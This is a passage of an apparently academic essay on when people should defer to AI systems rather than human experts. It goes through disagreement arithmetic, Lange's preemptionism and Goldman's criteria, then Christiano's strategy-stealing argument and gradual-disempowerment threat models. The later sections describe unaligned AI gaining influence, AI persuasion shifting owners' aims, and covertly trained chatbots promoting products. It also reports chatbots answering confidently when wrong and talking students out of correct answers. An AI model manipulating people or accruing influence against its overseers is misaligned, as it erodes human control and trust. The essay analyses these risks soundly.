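Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires more than accuracy. In their view, an expert understands the subject and exercises intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no duty to rely on a system just because it predicts well. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. The dermatologists who used CORA are plausible examples of such hybrids. A patient using a chatbot is a less plausible example, since Bean and colleagues' participants did no better with a chatbot than without one.

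An expert's understanding may matter even to someone who only wants the right answer. A doctor who understands why a treatment works, for example, can notice when a patient is unlike the textbook cases. But if researchers test enough unusual cases, that advantage should show up as greater accuracy. If it never does, understanding matters mainly to patients who want an explanation as well as a diagnosis.

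One of Mizrahi's two further arguments against artificial authorities uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth. If language models are bullshit machines, Mizrahi argues, their output deserves no epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in early 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, because people are right to believe clocks, which have no concern for truth either. Wyatt, in *Output first*, likewise proposes that philosophers judge language models by the quality of their output.

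Indifference to truth does more damage when a model lacks the information to answer correctly. A conscientious doctor admits not knowing, but *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) cites research finding that models had become more likely to answer questions they get wrong. A model could therefore be right most of the time and still give no warning when it is wrong.

The other argument is that a chatbot can't take responsibility for what it says. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's statements can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a similar problem in research. Scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check, but they can trust only those they can hold to account. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2,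 a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Nobody fully understands how it reaches a prediction, but scientists can rely on it because trustworthy researchers have tested its accuracy.

Accountability is useful evidence about a source with no known track record, since people who can lose a licence tend to be careful. It adds less evidence once the source has a good record. It still matters to a patient, because it affects who compensates her if the advice harms her.

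Another dispute concerns opacity. Most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning or a neural network's, and some philosophers conclude that patients may trust both in the same way. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

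Boisseau has a point, because another surgeon can follow the first one's reasoning and find the mistake, whereas even a neural network's developers can't fully follow how it reached an answer. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that this undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though their AI systems are often very accurate. But Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that a sound record of past success can justify trust in a system nobody can explain. Such a record can make up for much of the missing explanation, but only in cases similar to those it covers.

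### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

AI preemptionism is Lange's term for the view that an AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. The view has some appeal, since a specialised system doesn't tire and can improve faster than a doctor. But he argues that three old objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI.

Authorities miss things, so users need to tell them what they know. But a user who knows how often an AI system is right may assume it has already taken into account whatever she knows, and so not mention a fact that would have changed its answer.

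Deference can also trap people in a bad intellectual community. A follower can sometimes catch a human authority hesitating or contradicting himself, but Lange says AI systems show few such signs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, gives the example of Claire, whose upbringing taught her that white people are superior. Nobody stops her from changing her mind, but an AI system that shows her a correlation between skin colour and success without showing the causes could make that harder.

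The last objection is that a user who gives up her own reasons to defer to an AI may get none in return. This applies more to software that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons when asked. But those reasons can also lead users to accept bad advice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible step-by-step reasoning makes it seem more human and intellectually superior, which encourages deference.

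Lange therefore proposes that a user should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable;
- the system shows bias or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In ordinary cases this gives the same result as preemption. The two views differ most over the last condition. The woman whose daughter had a streptococcal infection could treat that fact as evidence about her own throat, which a preemptionist would set aside. But she could also treat it as evidence that the system had an incomplete history and is less reliable than usual in her case, which most preemptionists could accept.

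Lange also argues that his view helps doctors keep their skills, because they have to go on thinking about each case. But if a doctor too often trusts her own reasoning over a better system, today's patients receive worse care so that later patients have a doctor who can catch the system's mistakes. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities, though some carefully validated medical imaging software comes close.

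The condition about disagreement is incomplete because it helps a patient decide when to stop deferring but not what to believe next. When her doctor and an AI disagree, she needs help with both.

### What a disagreement shows

Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly, an expert answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

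system right, expert wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

system wrong, expert right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

The system and the doctor disagree on 14% of questions, and the system is right in 0.095/0.14, or about 68%, of those. The doctor is right in about one in three, so the doctor's disagreement is evidence that the system may be wrong. A patient who has heard that the system is 95% accurate may overlook this and expect it to be right 95% of the time when it contradicts her doctor.

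The less probable answer is sometimes the better one to act on. If wrongly following the system would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as wrongly following the doctor (0.095/0.045), the patient should follow the doctor, even though she thinks the system is probably right.

Doctors and AI systems learn from many of the same books and journals, so they probably share some mistakes. If a doctor is wrong on 10% of questions, the system is wrong on 5%, and both are wrong on a share c of all questions, the system is right in (0.10 − c)/(0.15 − 2c) of their disagreements.

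| Questions both get wrong | Questions on which they disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent mistakes) | 14% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 9% | 78% | 96.7% |
| 5% (every mistake the system makes) | 5% | 100% | 94.7% |

The more mistakes the system and the expert share, the more likely the system is to be right when they disagree, because fewer of its mistakes are ones the expert avoids. Shared mistakes also make agreement between them less reassuring. Preemptionists are at least right that if a patient knows only that the system is more accurate on questions like hers, she should believe it over the expert, however much their mistakes overlap.

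The answer changes if the expert has private information. Suppose that in one case out of five, the doctor has noticed something that the system doesn't know about. The averages of 90% and 95% could then hide two very different situations:

| | Expert's accuracy | System's accuracy | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert has extra evidence (20% of cases) | 98% | 85% | 10% |
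| Expert has none (80% of cases) | 88% | 97.5% | 84% |
| All cases | 90% | 95% | 67% |

A patient who follows the doctor in the first group and the system in the second will be right 97.6% of the time, which is better than always following either one. This favours Lange's view over strict preemption, but only if the patient can tell which group she is in. A doctor who claims special evidence in every disagreement gives her no way to tell, and people tend to think their own case is the exception. A doctor who can describe what she saw deserves more trust than one who reports only a feeling.

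The system's accuracy also has to be measured under conditions like those in which the patient uses it. If a 95% accurate system fell to 66% accuracy when a patient used it, roughly as GPT-4o did on a different kind of question in Bean and colleagues' experiment, it would be right in only about 18% of its disagreements with a 90% accurate doctor.

Combining what the doctor and the AI know may work better than choosing between them. Suppose an illness has four forms, and two facts about a patient together determine which one she has. The doctor knows one fact and the system knows the other. Each can narrow the four forms to two but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. Even someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right only 75% of the time, because sometimes both guess wrong. Anyone who knew both facts would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates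 the same limit in a simulation with two features and four possible answers. The woman with the sore throat might therefore do better to tell the chatbot what her doctor saw, and her doctor why the chatbot disagreed, than to choose between them.

A person who combines an AI's recommendation with her own judgement can become overconfident if she treats the two as independent when both draw on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this error in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is 50% likely, then sees a test result that favours it by 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure. The AI has seen only the same test result and is also 90% sure. If she counts its opinion as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, and becomes almost 99% sure, although the AI has added no information.

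In their model, the effect of this mistake depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the person benefits from the AI even when making the mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, having the person decide with the AI's help is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds a related limit for numerical predictions. If the human's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, the AI's signal is sure to help only if the AI is accurate enough and the human's own signal is noisy enough.

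These results are a problem for the total-evidence view, because a person who weighs all the evidence badly can do worse than one who just defers. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, letting it make the decisions eventually becomes best unless people get better at using its advice.

### How a layperson can tell which source is better

A patient rarely knows either accuracy figure. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Bell argues that consensus, bias and track record can also help people choose between AI systems, because they bear on how likely a source is to be right, whether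 or not it has a mind. Some of the five work much better for AI than others.

Arguments are a poor guide to whether a novice should trust an AI or an expert. Goldman doubted that novices could judge arguments directly, and warned that skill in debate can make someone seem better informed than they are. Chatbots are very skilled debaters, and in a study by Jones and colleagues, one talked many students out of a correct answer. Arguments do help when the novice can check each step, or have a program such as Lean check a proof, but then she no longer needs to defer.

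Consensus helps only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they would believe whatever he said. In the example above, suppose the patient sees a second doctor who is also right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the first doctor's and the system's. If both doctors disagree with the system, the chance that it is right falls from 68% to 19%. It would fall much less if the second doctor had only read the first one's notes.

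Asking other chatbots may add little for the same reason. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* notes that the usual guarantee for majority votes depends on uncorrelated errors, and cites evidence that alignment training makes models more alike. Agreement among three chatbots may therefore be hardly better evidence than one chatbot's answer. Disagreement is still a good reason for a user to look further.

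Credentials are much less developed for AI than for human experts. A medical licence shows that people who know medicine have examined the doctor, while a general chatbot has no equivalent. Its maker may publish high test scores, but the maker has an interest in the result, and the test may not resemble a conversation with a patient. Independent trials would be better evidence. A patient who deferred to a system because of such a trial would also be deferring to the researchers who ran it, so human experts would keep some of their authority.

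A chatbot's biases are hard for one user to detect but easier for auditors, who can ask it the same question a thousand times and change only a politician's party or a patient's sex. No doctor would agree to be tested this way. But whoever controls the chatbot can change it the day after the audit.

Track records are the most promising test. Goldman observed that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. An AI system can answer thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, whereas patients can seldom look up how often a particular doctor's diagnoses prove correct. To have an 80% chance of telling a source that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, someone would need roughly 430 checked answers from each. No patient will collect that many, but a hospital or regulator could. They would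 have to use questions like those patients ask, have patients do the asking, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

No event can settle a moral or artistic question the way an eclipse settles an astronomer's prediction. Nobody can count how often a chatbot was right about whether to leave a husband or which novel deserved a prize, so a person can't use its record to justify deferring to it over a priest or a critic. She could still appeal to Zagzebski's other justification, that the beliefs she gets from the chatbot are more likely to survive her own later reflection. But if she also uses the chatbot to do that reflecting, the survival of those beliefs is only weak evidence that she was right to defer to it.

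## Whether resources can buy or protect this authority

People who trust the wrong source may still own land, shares and the companies that make AI. If property protected their influence, their misplaced trust would do less lasting damage, because they could change their minds later and spend their money differently. A well-known argument about the long-run future suggests that people who own most of the world's resources are fairly safe in this way, but it works better for land and computers than for authority.

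### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. Suppose people divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI. The AI then has no advantage over any group, so each of the 100 players should expect 1% of the influence over the future, and people should expect 99% in total.

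This works only if each group can match whatever the AI does. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size could use a corresponding one to gain about as much flexible influence. It must be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas the AI may already know that it wants paperclips. Christiano calls this "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory in which "stealing" means copying. For example, if the AI makes money by buying a mine, people can tell their own AI to buy a mine and put the profits in their account.

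In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor proves a version of her symmetry argument for symmetric games in which the players' shares always add up to 1. In a symmetric game, if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor shows that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows its opponents' strategy.

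To prove this, she splits the majority into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and ignores anyone left over. Each group picks its actions at random, using the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, the minority and these k − 1 groups all have the same expected share, so the minority's is at most 1/k. With k = 100, the majority's expected share is at least 99%.

A narrower majority can get less than its proportional share. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides equally. Two allies pick different colours. If the other three split two and one, the larger group pays $3 and each member of the smaller group receives $1.50, so the allies gain 50 cents between them. If the other three all pick the same colour, the allies gain $3. The other three, though a majority, therefore lose money whatever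 they pick. If everyone starts with a dollar, the three can end up with at most $2.50 of the $5, exactly the half that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

Taylor also warns that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation, so it isn't obvious how to copy someone else's strategy. This is a serious problem for authority, because the result of an action depends on who performs it. A billionaire who published a respected critic's reviews word for word under his own name would not gain the critic's reputation. The total amount of authority can also change, whereas the shares in Taylor's games always add up to the same total.

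### Failures that concern authority

Christiano regards the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people might be able to build smart AI systems but not aligned ones, in which case they couldn't use AI to gain influence for themselves. In some of the others, people could lose their authority even if their AI did exactly what they asked.

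Christiano calls value drift between generations the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future could do little to fulfill them, because his heirs would inherit his land but grow up with different values. Christiano isn't very worried about this, because earlier generations made way for ours and later ones may be wiser than we are. He finds it much less clear when people should extend the same goodwill to an AI.

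He calls another failure "persuasion as fragility." If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can change what the owner wants, and the AI will then spend the owner's money on the rival's aims. The rival doesn't have to touch the AI or the owner's bank account. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on what an owner wants. The owner could protect herself by avoiding anyone who might manipulate her, but most people would find that a miserable way to live.

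Some aims can also be easier to argue for than others. A creed with one simple rule may spread faster and gain more influence than a set of values full of exceptions, even if both sides spend the same amount on equally good persuaders. Lukas Finnveden, who grouped the failures in a comment on Christiano's post, points out that this asymmetry matters as long as people remain an important part of the contest.

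Some strategies don't depend on resources. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a skilled member can manoeuvre to favour one set of values. Opponents who are just as rich may have no equivalent move. They could set up a different parliament, but he is unsure that even this would work. Prize juries and learned academies are similar. Anyone with money can found a new academy, but it is much harder to make scholars want to join.

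Christiano replies that a majority can stop a minority without copying its methods. Rohin Shah's summary of the post gives the example of people coordinating to shut down unaligned AI systems. People who held 99% of resources could likewise ban a manipulative chatbot instead of building their own. This is a good answer to manipulation that most people recognise, but a weaker one to slow persuasion, because each person the chatbot wins over shrinks the majority that might stop it.

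### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised several more problems in the comments on Christiano's post. One was that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people can't observe or understand, so an AI that serves those people might be unable to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI serving people wouldn't need to see the plan, because it could find the plan using the same method as the unaligned AI.

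Dai doubts that the method would work for an aligned AI. The unaligned AI plans for a fixed long-term goal, while the aligned one serves a user who may not realise which resources will matter. Dai counts reputations among these resources, so the objection applies to authority. For example, a university might protect its buildings and endowment, then discover too late that it needed the public's trust more.

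Christiano replies that a user who understands this argument will expect her rivals to gather useful things and will want her AI to do the same. Dai compares her to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that her opponent keeps getting better positions, but she can respond only by letting her own AI choose every move. If Dai is right, people could protect their influence only by deferring to an AI about how to protect it, and they would lose some authority by doing so.

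Dai sees a deeper conflict between long-term success and corrigibility, which here means roughly that an AI respects its users' current wishes and lets them correct it. Dai argues that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goal without that limit. Christiano says he means the wishes people would have on reflection, not whatever they say they want. But another commenter, Issa Rice, points out that a person may be unhappy now with what she would choose on reflection. An AI that followed the reflective choice would be claiming to know her values better than she does.

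Dai also questions whether people can safely put off decisions about values until the contest for resources is over. Large groups may find it hard to coordinate, and some highly consequential decisions may have to be made sooner. Christiano, who shares part of this concern, worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. They would then lose their property through a mistake about whom to trust.

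### When owners keep their property but change their aims

An invented example shows how influence could shift without any such handover. Suppose people own everything and AI systems own nothing. Each year, 2% of the owners who still have their own aims adopt aims suggested by their AI advisers. One might leave her fortune to a cause that a chatbot recommended, for instance. After 35 years, the share of owners who still have their own aims is

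0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

If both groups are equally rich, about half of all human-owned resources now serve aims that AI systems suggested, although ownership hasn't changed. The result depends heavily on how many people adopt these aims and how many later abandon them:

| Owners who adopt AI-suggested aims each year | Adopters who return to their own aims each year | Resources serving AI-suggested aims after 35 years | In the very long run |
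|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 51% | 100% |
| 2% | 1% | 44% | 67% |
| 2% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.5% | none | 16% | 100% |

All these numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real rates. The table also treats AI-suggested aims as a single group. If ten chatbots recommended ten conflicting causes, no single AI or company would have gained control of half the world's wealth.

People have always changed their aims because of books, sermons and marriages, and many of these changes were improvements. A slaveholder who freed his slaves because a pamphlet persuaded him was hardly harmed by the change. On this view, people lose nothing when they change their aims because of arguments they endorse. If owners would endorse nine in ten of the changes after careful reflection, the troubling changes fall from 2% to 0.2% a year, which adds up to about 7% of resources after 35 years.

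This reply is convincing, but only for changes that come from arguments. In Landes and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's recommendation shifted people's moral judgments even when the chatbot gave no reasons. Someone who adopts an aim that way may never have considered whether she endorses it.

### "Gradual Disempowerment" on culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. People now influence these systems partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need them. A government that depends on workers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, and AI that can do their work weakens that reason.

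Ideas have similarly depended on human minds to carry them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually run out of believers, which limited how harmful a culture could become. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could remove this limit by producing culture, selecting what spreads and eventually becoming part of the audience. Ideas could then pass from one AI to another regardless of their effect on people. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer protect even their basic interests.

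*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar future, in which people are numerous and prosperous and may keep their formal authority but have no real influence. It counts this loss of influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a society that followed chatbots' taste in novels for twenty years and then went back to its critics would not have been permanently disempowered.

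The shift could begin well before AI systems act alone. Sharma and colleagues, who studied how Claude might distort its users' values, expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. Faster teams could drive out people who work without AI, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. The change would be hard to see from outside because every article or film would have a human name on it.

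Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that this kind of account includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, so he expects conflict and reversals instead of a smooth decline. Deezer's filters and the advisory group that mathematicians set up for themselves are already small examples. But he also describes how expectations can fulfil themselves, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. If enough students expect AI to replace critics, few of them will train as critics, and AI may take over the role without being better at it.

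Another objection is that people can't lose control of something they never controlled. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the argument relies on today's institutions being aligned with people well enough to correct themselves, without measuring whether they are. Both are right that the starting point matters. Still, groups such as doctors and editors have had cultural influence, and they can lose it even if humanity as a whole was never in control.

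### Why owners might stay in charge

Somebody owns each AI system and the channels through which it reaches people. Whoever controls a system can change overnight what millions of people read, which no bishop or newspaper editor could do as cheaply. Rich opponents can respond by training a rival model and giving it away. Cowen expects this to make AI fairly decentralised, since people were already copying DeepSeek's models for very little money. He also doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude against people.

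Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI produces most songs and articles, producers will have to offer what people want to buy as long as people keep most of the money. Davidson accepts that AI may exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects its victims to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy people who make better choices. He finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when the AI is misaligned or when power ends up with a few people.

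A commenter on Davidson's post argues that money could also protect people from clever persuaders. The commenter's example is the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to aristocratic privilege, partly because nobody equally witty was writing on the other side. With AI, wit may no longer be scarce. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-written content, that content might be almost as entertaining as the other 99%, and people might prefer its message. This is one of the better arguments that resources protect authority, because it requires people to keep only a small share of them. It fails if one side's case is inherently easier to make, or if audiences also care who is speaking.

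### Why money might not be enough

In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that economists tend to take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. If AI shapes what people like, their spending will reward whatever AI has led them to want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run by Indian and Pakistani citizens, which he said influence right-wing discussion on X and, through it, Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that such ideas have mostly reduced Musk's influence and that, unlike in this example, people would own the AI systems doing the persuading.

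Ownership may offer less protection than it seems to. Another participant, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that people already produce clickbait because it pays, and that companies owned by shareholders would compete to produce more of it. A shareholder may dislike the resulting culture and still want her dividend. If one company stops, a competitor can take its audience. Davidson's argument about demand is stronger when people can see the harm, as with an obvious addiction, than when AI changes their idea of a good life.

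Kulveit also compares future owners to the British monarch, in whose name the state collects taxes that he can't spend as he likes. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power subtly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The objection weakens the comparison as an account of how power is gradually lost, but the comparison still shows that someone can formally own something without controlling it.

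Moreover, audiences decide whom to respect. Musk could pay for millions of Grokipedia articles, but he could not buy the site many readers, and praise loses most of its value when people know it was paid for. AI may make it easier to hide that influence was bought. A patron who bribes a critic has to rely on the critic's silence, whereas a company can quietly train its own chatbot to praise a product. Money may therefore buy more authority through AI than it could through human critics, as long as people don't find out.

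In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that if owners lose influence over culture, they should not count on elections or regulation to restore it. If companies, states and culture all come to rely less on people, each remedy puts more strain on a system that is itself weakening. The remedies sound reasonable because states can regulate companies and culture can influence states. They are more promising today than they would be in the future he describes, because legislators still need votes and singers still need listeners.

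### Who would gain

When people defer to a chatbot instead of a doctor, it is unclear who gains the authority the doctor loses. The AI gains something lasting only if it has aims of its own that its controller can't easily change, which is the situation in Christiano's argument. A chatbot whose company can retrain it next month has authority in that people believe it, but the company decides how long it keeps saying the same things. Some of a model's leanings may also be accidents of training that serve nobody's purpose.

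Companies that control platforms are more likely to benefit, even where people continue to prefer human work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) considers the possibility that buyers will pay extra for human-made work. Platforms could keep much of that premium because they control verification, search rankings and access to buyers. Rich customers could avoid the platforms by commissioning artists they know. Everyone else would depend on a platform to decide which artists count as human, and this would give the platform some cultural authority as well as income.

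A government can gain by telling controllers what their models may say, without owning a model or winning an audience. Its advantage is the power to make and enforce rules, which even a very rich group of citizens can't simply copy. But the officials in charge may not benefit. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people who nominally run it. Davidson asks why officials who saw this happening wouldn't change the systems' goals. They probably would if they noticed early and agreed on what to change.

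The experts whose work AI repeats could gain too. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans to regard large models as a cultural technology, closer to the printing press or a market than to a mind. On this view, models summarise what people have written and lose some of the detail. A patient who believes a chatbot about antibiotics may be unknowingly deferring to the doctors who wrote the guidelines. The medical profession would keep much of its power to define illness, but individual doctors could lose patients, income and credit.

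Experts can also learn from AI. The same paper cites research on the board game Go, in which superhuman programs led human players to make better and more original moves. But Go players can test a new move by playing it, and the rules determine who won. In medicine, a guideline revision is a better test of who holds the authority. If chatbots soon give the new advice, the profession still has much of its authority. If a company or government can keep them giving the old advice, and patients still believe it, the authority has passed to that company or government.
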